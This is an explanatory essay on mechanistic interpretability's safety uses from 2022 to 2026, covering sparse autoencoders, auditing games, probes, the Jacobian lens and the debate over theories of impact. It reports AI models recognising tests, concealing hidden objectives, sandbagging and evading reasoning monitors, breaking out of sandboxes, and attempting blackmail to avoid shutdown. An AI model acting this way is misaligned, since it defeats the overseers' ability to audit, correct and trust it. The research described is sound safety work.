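In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, one of the main researchers on the induction-head paper, collected the arguments he had heard. He was at Anthropic at the time but stressed that the views were his own. A small discussion group then rated each of the 19 theories out of ten. Nanda warned readers not to take these quick ratings seriously, but they roughly indicate what the group found convincing.

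| Aim | Theories on the list | Rank in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about AI and its dangers | Speed up other alignment research; predict future systems; test whether expected dangers exist; forecast sudden changes | 1, 7, 4, 11 |
| Check a model | Audit it; audit it for deception; use AI systems to interpret stronger ones | 3, 2, 9 |
| Improve training | Improve human feedback; check each step of a training scheme; reward good readings from interpretability tools; intervene during training; favour models with short explanations | 8, 5, 13, 6, 10 |
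| Influence people and institutions | Help developers trust each other; set norms; enable regulation; help the field understand failures; make its ignorance more obvious | 19, 12, 18, 14, 16 |
| Avoid building agents | Use models as microscopes | 17 |
| No specific aim | Understanding opaque systems is bound to help | 15 |

The group preferred theories about research and auditing to theories about institutions, none of which ranked above 12th. Microscope AI, which Olah had put last in 2019, also ranked low.

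Auditing for deception ranked second. Nanda thought it might work even if nobody could understand a whole model, because an auditor could examine randomly chosen parts. If 1% of a model's features are involved in deception, an auditor who examines 300 random features has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are involved, the chance is 26%. For the theory to work, the auditor must also recognize such a feature, which superposition makes harder, and the developers must be willing to hold the model back.

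Nanda was less enthusiastic about using interpretability tools directly in training. If developers add a tool's deception reading to the error that training reduces, training could favour either an honest model or a deceptive one that fools the tool, depending on how hard the tool is to fool. Suppose an openly deceptive model has an error of 1.0 and a reading of 0.8, for a total of 1.8, while an honest model has an error of 1.1 and a reading of 0. A deceptive model that fools the tool also has a reading of 0, so training favours it if its error is 1.05. But if hiding the deception takes up so much of the model's capacity that its error rises to 1.2, training favours the honest model.

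Nanda thought a deceptive model might be easy to catch after training because it had never received feedback on how its internal thoughts looked. Others in the group answered that a sophisticated deceiver might learn to avoid suspicious thoughts even without that feedback. They preferred to use interpretability tools during training, while any deception was still crude, to steer the process away from producing deceptive models.

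Most of these arguments had been made before. Nanda credited Hubinger's 2019 post for several of them and quoted its comparison with bridges. *Transparency and AGI safety*, a post written while Olah's team was still at OpenAI, had also proposed auditing models before release and using interpretability to predict future AI. Nanda used induction heads as an example of how understanding current models might help with such predictions, although that research was already complete. The list therefore gave reasons to value work that was already under way, but it doesn't show that the work began for those reasons.

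The theory ranked 15th was a question, "do we even need a theory of impact?" In a later review, Nanda said he had written the list in one to three hours. He was still undecided about whether researchers should think about such theories day to day or simply try to do good science, but he thought it better to have many possible benefits in mind than to plan everything around one fragile theory. The list drew extensive criticism in 2023.

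### Two communities, one subject

The researchers who moved from images to text entered a field that computational linguists had been building for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newcomers' approach had been new in computer vision but directly continued existing work in language. Many came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they thought advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in alignment argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many linguists didn't know how much work the newcomers were doing.

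When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences, some of the linguists complained that the newcomers' papers ignored or rediscovered older results. Belinkov called one 2023 paper important but said it failed to engage with about five years of research. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi wrote that another finding was probably not new. Belinkov and Artzi had both received grants from Open Philanthropy's 2022 programme, so people on both sides of the dispute had received safety money.

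The history of a method called activation patching supports the complaint. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher copies one activation vector from the first run into the second. If the answer changes to "Paris", the vector carries information about the city, and the model uses that information. In a guide to the field, Nanda credited the method to a 2022 paper, but two other teams had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed the method, but not the 2022 paper, as mechanistic interpretability.

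Other work was more original. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, but the induction-head papers explained how pairs of heads work together. The evidence for the linguists' broader complaint is mostly social media posts, which show that they were frustrated but not how much of the new research repeated their work.

In his guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and taste in research, but he didn't try to separate the fields by a strict definition. The newcomers were especially interested in circuits and in how abilities develop during training, while the linguists made more use of grammar and formal language theory. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who write from the linguists' side, credit the newcomers with bringing energy and resources, and with much of the field's new popularity.

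The groups gradually moved closer together. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and experienced language researchers spoke at the newcomers' meetings. Many linguists adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work. They had practical reasons to, since students were keen on the subject and funders were looking for people to support. The newcomers still rarely submitted papers to the linguists' specialist venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe thought curiosity and a sense of social responsibility motivated people on both sides, but warned that some of the people and money might leave if the alignment community lost interest in mechanistic interpretability. By 2023, several members of that community were already questioning the field's value.

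## Have the promised safety uses arrived? Evidence from 2023 to 2026

The main promise of Chris Olah's 2019 safety case was that developers could audit a new model's internals and discard the model if they found something dangerous. By 2023 interpretability researchers had funding, recruits and a list of 19 proposed ways their work could make AI safer, but most of their detailed findings still concerned image classifiers and small language models. Over the next three years they tried their methods on commercial chatbots, and some checked whether simpler methods worked as well.

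### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes an audit difficult because it mixes many features in the same neurons. In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues at Anthropic tried to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the network under study. For an activation vector x, it calculates

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

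The encoder, in the top line, turns x into a long list f, with one number for each direction in a dictionary. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the layer has neurons. The decoder multiplies each direction (a column of W_d, with length 1) by its number in f and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The constants b_e and b_d are also learned. Training tries to minimize

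L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, which is small when x̂ is close to x. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which is small when few dictionary entries are active, and λ sets its strength.

The first section described two neurons that represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a dictionary contains exactly these directions and x is (1, 0). The list f = (1, 0, 0) reconstructs x perfectly. But the three directions add up to zero, so f = (2, 1, 1) also reconstructs it perfectly. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first list and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first list, which has only one active feature.

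The penalty also distorts the result. In this example, f = (0.95, 0, 0) has a total of 0.0975, lower than the correct answer's 0.1, and a feature with a true value below 0.05 disappears. The penalty can also merge features. If "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions and every dog activates both at 1, using two separate entries adds a penalty of 2λ, but using one entry that points halfway between them adds only 1.41λ. The "animal" entry may then stay at zero whenever the animal is a dog, which researchers call feature absorption. This could mislead an auditor, because an entry that seems to mean "deception" might miss a common kind of deception that has its own entry.

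Bricken's team started with a one-layer transformer. By 2024 Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, according to Amodei. One feature represented hedging or hesitating, and another represented genres of music that express discontent. Nobody could label 30 million features by hand, so Anthropic had an AI system describe them. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million features covered at most about 3% of them, and auditors were still far from having a complete list.

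The method is much older than its use in AI safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces it to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 study in which Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. Anthropic used the method to address neurons with several meanings, a problem that had already appeared in the pictures of the Distill period. The company contributed the application to language models, the scale and a safety reason for funding the work.

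### An audit with a planted fault

In 2025 Anthropic ran a language-model version of the auditing game that Olah's Clarity team had devised for image classifiers. Chatbots learn partly from reward models, programs that score answers in place of a human judge. One team taught a chatbot that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The chatbot learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Other teams then tried to discover this objective, with or without access to the model's internals.

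Amodei reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. This was an advance on 2019, when the game had rules but no published results. However, it doesn't show that the teams needed the tools. Sam Marks, one of the organizers, later wrote that semantic search was a good alternative. It lets an auditor search a model's training data for passages with a similar meaning, rather than the same words, without looking inside the model. Marks concluded that interpretability beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than he had thought.

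Semantic search needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. A newer tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), seems to help in that situation. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation vector in English, and the other learns to reconstruct the vector from that description. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction. The tool is still an autoencoder, but it encodes the vector as sentences instead of the list f.

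On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with this tool did better than those without it, and some succeeded without access to the training data. Anthropic ran the evaluation itself, and researchers had again planted the fault. The descriptions also need checking, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the text is true. If the describing copy always wrote "the user is angry" for a particular activation pattern, the other copy could learn to reconstruct that pattern even when nobody was angry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to test their findings on real models.

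The audit was built for safety from the start. Its tools were not all new, since sparse autoencoders came from the study of vision.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried using sparse autoencoders for a more ordinary task, detecting whether a user was asking a language model for something harmful. The method had to work even if the request included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's safety training. They picked a task with measurable results that mattered to people outside interpretability.

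They also thought sparse autoencoders might help probes cope with unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation vector, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that can use only a few meaningful entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has less opportunity to do this.

The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Some harmful prompts had one of four jailbreaks attached, such as an instruction to play a character. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but only asked the model to count the words in that text. For the hardest test, the team used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

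The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single dictionary entry could not separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 entries did well on prompts like those in training but noticeably worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. This probe also did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had probably lost some relevant information, which no probe could recover from x̂. The sparsity penalty could be responsible, since it removes weak features. The team also considered that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent, and that the linear probe on x might succeed by combining many other concepts.

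The autoencoder did help with the data. The team used it to quickly discover that harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, and removed these differences before the comparison. The linear probes therefore benefited from the autoencoder. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, suggests that the autoencoder wasn't essential. The study reports that simpler methods could find such problems about as well, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a combination of simple methods brought no consistent improvement.

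Marks objected to reading the DeepMind result as a failure of sparse autoencoders in particular. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a classifier that works better on new prompts. Another commenter pointed out that people had defined "harmful intent" in advance, while the autoencoder may have found a slightly different concept that the model uses. If the two agreed in 98% of cases, the model's own concept would be more useful for predicting its behaviour, but the probe would still score better on the human labels. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the answer, argues that tests with clean labels and little change between training and use may underestimate sparse autoencoders. This applies less to the DeepMind test, which changed both the jailbreaks and the data collections between training and testing.

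Academic researchers developed linear probes and also warned that a probe may find information the network doesn't use. This matters less for a monitor whose only aim is to flag harmful requests, because a reliable signal is enough whether or not the model uses it. For this reason Marks doesn't count a probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it found. His definition excludes the most successful tool in this comparison, which came from interpretability research but is no longer used to explain the model.

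Probes also need very little computation. For each word or word fragment, a linear probe on Gemma performs a few thousand multiplications, while the model itself performs billions. Smith and colleagues predicted that developers could use probes to monitor their most advanced models for unsafe behaviour, but they weren't describing a monitor already in use. Anthropic has put a different kind of monitor into service. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the company asks Claude for a short written assessment of a conversation right after it answers. This has run on a large part of Claude's traffic since June 2026. On one model, it caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. It passes the conversations it flags on for review and doesn't block anything. Reviewers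 can easily understand a written assessment, but unlike a probe, this method relies on the model to assess the conversation honestly and competently.

A probe has a different weakness, because it needs labelled examples. Harmful requests are easy to collect, but cases in which a model secretly pursued its own goal are much harder to collect. Marks thought most of the value of interpretability might lie in situations where labelled examples are hard to get. For instance, a model that tells people what they already believe and a model that tells them the truth will give the same answer whenever people are right. One reader doubted this would be a common problem in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better data.

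### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic has studied the internals of several models before releasing them, mostly because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. It publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and how it was tested. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has more than 20 pages on the model's internals. One part compares the model's representations at different points in training, an approach Olah's team called model diffing in 2019. Another covers experiments on suppressing signs of test recognition, including the one described in the first section.

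Anthropic tried sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles as "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An attribution graph traces how features lead to an answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may activate a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente's team also used its natural language autoencoders in the audit and found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test even when its written text didn't mention one.

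Suppressing these signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6 led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to its system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that test recognition wasn't distorting the results much, but expected later models to recognize tests better and mention it less.

With Claude Mythos Preview, also in 2026, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders during training as well. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside reader's notes on the system card, describes an autoencoder placed about two thirds of the way through the model, with features labeled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", among others. According to *Section 4b* of the same notes, an automated system regularly sampled the model's output from training and used features like these to flag transcripts. Anthropic repeated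 this kind of internal check for its next model, Opus 4.7.

This is close to the process oversight that Olah's group imagined in 2018, but flagging transcripts for people to read doesn't train the model to avoid the features, so it puts much less pressure on the model to hide them.

### Words a model is ready to say

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced a simpler way to read activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation vector would tend to make the model write, now or later. It improves on an older method, the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the last one. For each layer, Gurnee's team calculates

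J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activation vector at that layer and h_final is the vector at the end of the model. J is a table of slopes. Each entry measures how much one number in h_final changes when one number in h rises slightly. The team averages the slopes over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions in the text. It then calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

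Here "norm" rescales the vector, and W_U is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for every word or word fragment.

Suppose a model has two activations, h = (0.5, 2), and two words, "bridge" and "fake". Raising the first activation by 1 adds 2 to the score for "bridge" and nothing to the score for "fake". Raising the second by 1 adds 0.1 for "bridge" and 1.5 for "fake". Without the rescaling, "bridge" scores 1.2 and "fake" scores 3, and softmax gives "fake" 86%. The lens would list "fake" first, even if the model went on to write something else. Averaging over many prompts matters because in a single text an activation might lead to "fake" for an accidental reason, such as the model copying a list.

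The team applied the lens to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". They then removed the directions for about 30 words and fragments related to testing. After that, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from 0 of 180.

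If the removal had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered half would be less than 1 in 8,000. So the model very probably behaved well partly because it recognised the test. It must have had other reasons too, because it still refused in most of the altered runs, often on ethical grounds. The result is similar to the roughly 8% misbehaviour in Anthropic's earlier experiment, which used a direction from a single pair of prompts, although the tests may differ in other ways. The lens has the advantage of showing researchers which words to remove.

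Gurnee and colleagues also returned to the chatbot from the 2025 audit. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words just as the model began to answer. At least one of the two regularly appeared, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but neither ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word. However, the researchers already knew which words to look for. In their examples, most of the top words were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to notice the odd ones.

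Another experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret such words. Researchers trained a model first on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then on tasks where it learned to cheat. On ordinary programming requests, the lens listed words such as "secretly" and "fraud", which hardly appeared in a comparison model. But many of these words already appeared after training on the documents alone, before the model had learned to cheat on the tasks. They may therefore reflect the documents' descriptions of the model as well as any intention to deceive, though they would still be a good reason to investigate.

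The lens has other limits. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The team also warns that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the representations the lens detects. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can at least use the method.

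The paper ends with a new way to train models. Gurnee's team taught a model what to say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on ethical principles. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the implanted concepts from its activations. This suggests that the representations a model uses to talk about its reasoning also help to produce its behaviour. But if developers train a model this way, finding the concept "honest" in its activations becomes weaker evidence that it is honest.

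Several parts of this research go back to work done for other reasons. The slopes are the same kind of gradient that Simonyan's team used for saliency maps in 2013, applied to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Global workspace theory comes from neuroscience, where it is meant to explain conscious access. The paper begins by comparing the human mind to an ocean, and turns to auditing only after long experiments on how much the workspace can hold. Anthropic's announcement, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), opens by discussing the reader's brain. As with *Toy Models of Superposition*, the researchers were plainly interested in the phenomenon itself.

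### When written reasoning becomes less reliable

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. This text is much easier to read than activations. As long as it reveals what a model is doing, developers have a convenient, low-effort alternative to methods that examine the model's internals.

In September 2026 that alternative began to look less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages in ordinary-looking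 text.

These results mostly concern what Astra can do when told to, not what it tends to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But this difference may partly reflect how the monitor works, since it reads the model's reasoning and may flag a model less often if that reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concluded that developers need auditing methods that don't rely only on written reasoning.

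The model's design raised a further worry, that more of its calculation could take place without a written record. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once before producing the next piece of text. The safety experts interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies following OpenAI and going further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

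All this makes internal methods more valuable if they work, because activations exist whether or not a model writes anything down, but it isn't evidence that they do. Researchers developed most of these methods on ordinary transformers. In a looped model, the same layer may represent different things on each pass, so researchers would have to check that a probe or lens made for one pass is still accurate on the next.

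### Demonstrations and decisions

Interpretability clearly changed some research decisions. Smith's team cleaned its data because of what the sparse autoencoder revealed, then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of the comparison's results. The test-recognition experiments on Sonnet 4.5 also changed how people should read a safety test, since a misbehaviour rate of 0% could no longer count as proof that the model would never misbehave.

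It is much harder to show that interpretability changed a decision to release a model. Olah's mulligan would be the clearest case, but Anthropic released both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 after examining their internals. The findings may have made the company more confident or led it to adjust the training. Showing that they affected its decisions would require knowing what it would have decided without them.

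Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of how much a company can rely on such evidence. One of its central claims is that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an analysis of how the company trained its current models, and an alignment assessment. The alignment assessment for Opus 4.6 included interpretability, so interpretability is probably part of the support for this claim. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. A month later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on the same report when it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low.

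This is a smaller role than Amodei hoped for in 2025. He described a "brain scan" that would detect a wide range of faults, and set the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues were still asking whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures, and warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. They describe mechanistic interpretability as one approach among many.

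Their author list also shows how far the safety agenda has absorbed the older research. It includes Yoshua Bengio, who worked on activation maximization in 2009 and probes in 2016; Yanai Elazar, who introduced amnesic probing; and Naomi Saphra, who wrote about the conflict between the linguists and the newcomers.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released its newest models, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company had tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most of the tasks could be completed only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos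 5.

But in testing overall, the new models also wrote more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be under evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It lists its sources of evidence as interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external tests. The sandbox figures alone can't show how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognizing a test. Suppressing that recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, is one of the few experiments that could separate the two effects.

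## The dispute over whether interpretability needs a theory of change, 2022 to 2026

While interpretability was first being used in safety testing, researchers were arguing about whether the field should aim at such uses. Neel Nanda raised the question in his 2022 list of theories of impact, and a year later a critic rejected nearly every theory on it.

### Segerie's objections

The critic, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, taught courses on AI safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he admitted that he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers could argue about precise points, which they did at length.

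Segerie's broadest claim was that anyone who wants to do something with interpretability can probably do it better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, he thought, it would most likely have found it by prompting the model. He wanted developers to keep models reasoning in plain English that people can read. Evan Hubinger, whom Segerie had quoted on how hard it is to detect deception from the inside, replied that the other methods were even harder. A model need not write down its deception in a recognizable form. The decline in what people can learn from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning gives some support to Hubinger's doubt.

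Segerie also rejected Nanda's suggestion that work like the induction-head study could help people predict future AI. He objected that researchers could see the sudden improvement in copying just by measuring the models' loss and testing them on random sequences. By looking inside the models, they learned only that induction heads formed at the same time. A commenter answered that nobody expected current tools to predict anything, and that the theory was about what better tools might do. That is a fair reading of Nanda, but it means that no failure of current tools can count against the theory.

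Segerie considered auditing for deception the main motivation for the field, but thought it was out of reach. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deceptive models. Segerie put the field at level two. He also quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception when someone examines it. It might behave well whenever it sees an overseer and have no plan to seize power until it gets a chance, just as a factory robot has no plan for a jungle.

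A later commenter called Hubinger's point out of date, citing a 2025 OpenAI study of a model that had learned to cheat in training. The model looked completely aligned on the main test, but a sparse autoencoder feature for a "toxic persona" was more active in it than in the original model. That was a useful warning, but it doesn't answer Hubinger's point, because a model with no current plan to deceive might not activate any such feature.

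Segerie was most confident in his attack on "enumerative safety", the plan to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting weapons. Abilities such as hacking depend on many features working together, each of which may be harmless on its own. Nobody could check all the combinations, since the 30 million features that Anthropic later found in Claude 3 Sonnet form about 450 trillion pairs. He added that researchers still had no proper definition of a feature. A commenter replied that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy concepts too, and that people have learned a great deal by using them. This answers the complaint about definitions but doesn't address the problem of combinations.

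Segerie also doubted that people would learn much about the world by using models as microscopes. He pointed out that researchers studying the chess program AlphaZero probed only for concepts people already had, and gained no new insight into chess. Go players learn from programs' moves without looking at the programs' weights. Bau was more hopeful in 2025, when he cited work by Lisa Schut as a sign that AI systems can teach people things no human has known.

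Segerie thought interpretability could even be harmful because it gave people a false sense of control, as the saliency maps that failed the 2018 sanity checks had done. He also thought it was already speeding up AI, which Ray Arnold and others had raised with Chris Olah in 2019 only as a possible risk. One of his examples was a method for speeding up language models that closely resembles the logit lens. But the paper he cited doesn't mention the logit lens, so the method may have been developed independently.

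Segerie was also troubled by how many newcomers interpretability attracted. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability. He thought many of these people would do more good elsewhere, especially in technical work for AI governance. Someone who had run the programme replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the post as a whole but accepted that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

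### Does the argument for curiosity prove too much?

Ngo's main objection was about how people can justify research. A few months earlier, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) had described the hopes behind his team's work on superposition. Segerie compared its closing section, on beauty and curiosity, to a hymn and asked whether interpretability was "just an exploration driven by curiosity waiting for serendipity".

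Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to think about new science, because nobody could have described the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was. He thought people in alignment spent too much time working backwards from the outcome they wanted, and too little looking for questions on which experiments give useful feedback. Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much", because it would excuse any research, and that people with limited time and money have to compare the likely benefits and difficulties of different research directions.

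Segerie is right that the example of electricity can't help anyone choose between two projects. But Ngo also argued more specifically that interpretability was the best available route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that it had already led to general findings such as superposition and induction heads. Another commenter disagreed. He thought researchers who wanted a theory of deep learning should work on the theory directly and use interpretability to find out where it fails.

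In a later review of his post, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more hopeful about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and related methods, but he still stood by his claims about priorities.

### Casper's engineers and Hendrycks's early doubts

Segerie had begun by rereading *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts by Stephen Casper. As Segerie summarizes it, Casper complained that practitioners hardly used interpretability tools in real applications, and that nobody had publicly reported using one in a leading model such as ChatGPT. The image generator Stable Diffusion used a much simpler method to censor its output. Its filter turned each picture into a vector and blocked the picture if the vector's cosine similarity to that of any forbidden concept was above a threshold.

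Casper also objected to grading different kinds of solutions "on different curves". Segerie illustrated this with a 2023 paper that described effective attacks on the safety training of leading chatbots, developed without studying the models' internals. If interpretability researchers had found the same attacks by studying circuits, Segerie thought, people in AI safety would have been ecstatic.

In a comment on Segerie's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind defended the company's interpretability research as a bet on new abilities that later alignment methods could build on. On this view, it is too early to ask whether engineers use the tools. But such a bet needs a date by which it should have produced results, and Shah didn't give one. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories were multiplying, but that people in the field still met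 with reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Casper's complaint about leading models, at least, no longer holds, since Anthropic has used interpretability to examine several models before release.

Dan Hendrycks rejected the mechanistic programme more completely in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 article he wrote with Laura Hiscott. In December of that year, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was giving up on complete reverse engineering. A commenter who was evidently Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and partly blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah for the programme's long dominance.

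This commenter could point to a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine learning safety, from which he had left out interpretability because of his doubts. That is good evidence that he was sceptical early, not just in hindsight, but it doesn't show that he foresaw the particular problems DeepMind's team ran into. Even if admiration for Olah helped the programme spread, that has no bearing on whether its methods work.

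### A race between understanding and power

Segerie proposed slowing down and avoiding building opaque AI. Dario Amodei, by contrast, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that nobody can stop AI's progress, but that people can influence the order in which things happen. He wanted interpretability to succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

He traced many of AI's dangers to the opacity of its models. Developers who don't understand how a model works can't rule out that it will do something they never intended. They discover jailbreaks only by trying them, so they can't systematically block them all. Because nobody can directly observe deceitful thoughts in a model, the debate about deception rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Opacity also rules out some ordinary uses, such as mortgage decisions that the law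 requires lenders to explain.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds a case from the same month, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became clear only when users reported it after release. The incident doesn't prove that the methods Goodfire sells would have found the problem.

Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 was to reliably detect most model problems.

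To gain time, Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field and governments to make companies disclose their safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. A two-year delay might not be enough. By his own figures, powerful AI could arrive in 2027 and the diagnostic tool in 2030, so the delay would still leave a year in which nobody could properly examine the most powerful systems. Amodei argued that even partial progress would be useful, because every advance helps people find more faults.

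This argument gives interpretability a deadline as well as a purpose. But the essay barely compares interpretability with what the same people could achieve in other kinds of safety work, a comparison Segerie would have asked for.

### Nanda changes course

Nanda, who by then led Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was losing faith in the kind of tool that Amodei wanted. Introducing a September 2025 interview with him for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post about the interview, quotes Nanda as saying that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". He didn't see how people could ever understand enough of a model's messy details to give robust guarantees about it.

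In December his team published the position paper that Hendrycks commented on. The team said it would now choose problems by their relevance to safety and check its progress on measurable tasks, and it called on others to do the same. Each project needs what the paper calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as detecting deception in future systems. Nobody can test methods on models that don't exist yet, so researchers choose a proxy task on a current model, such as catching a chatbot when it lies about having faked a test. If success at the task wouldn't convince them they were closer to the goal, they should choose another task. The team warned that a proxy can still mislead, because a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark but miss any model that lies without writing this.

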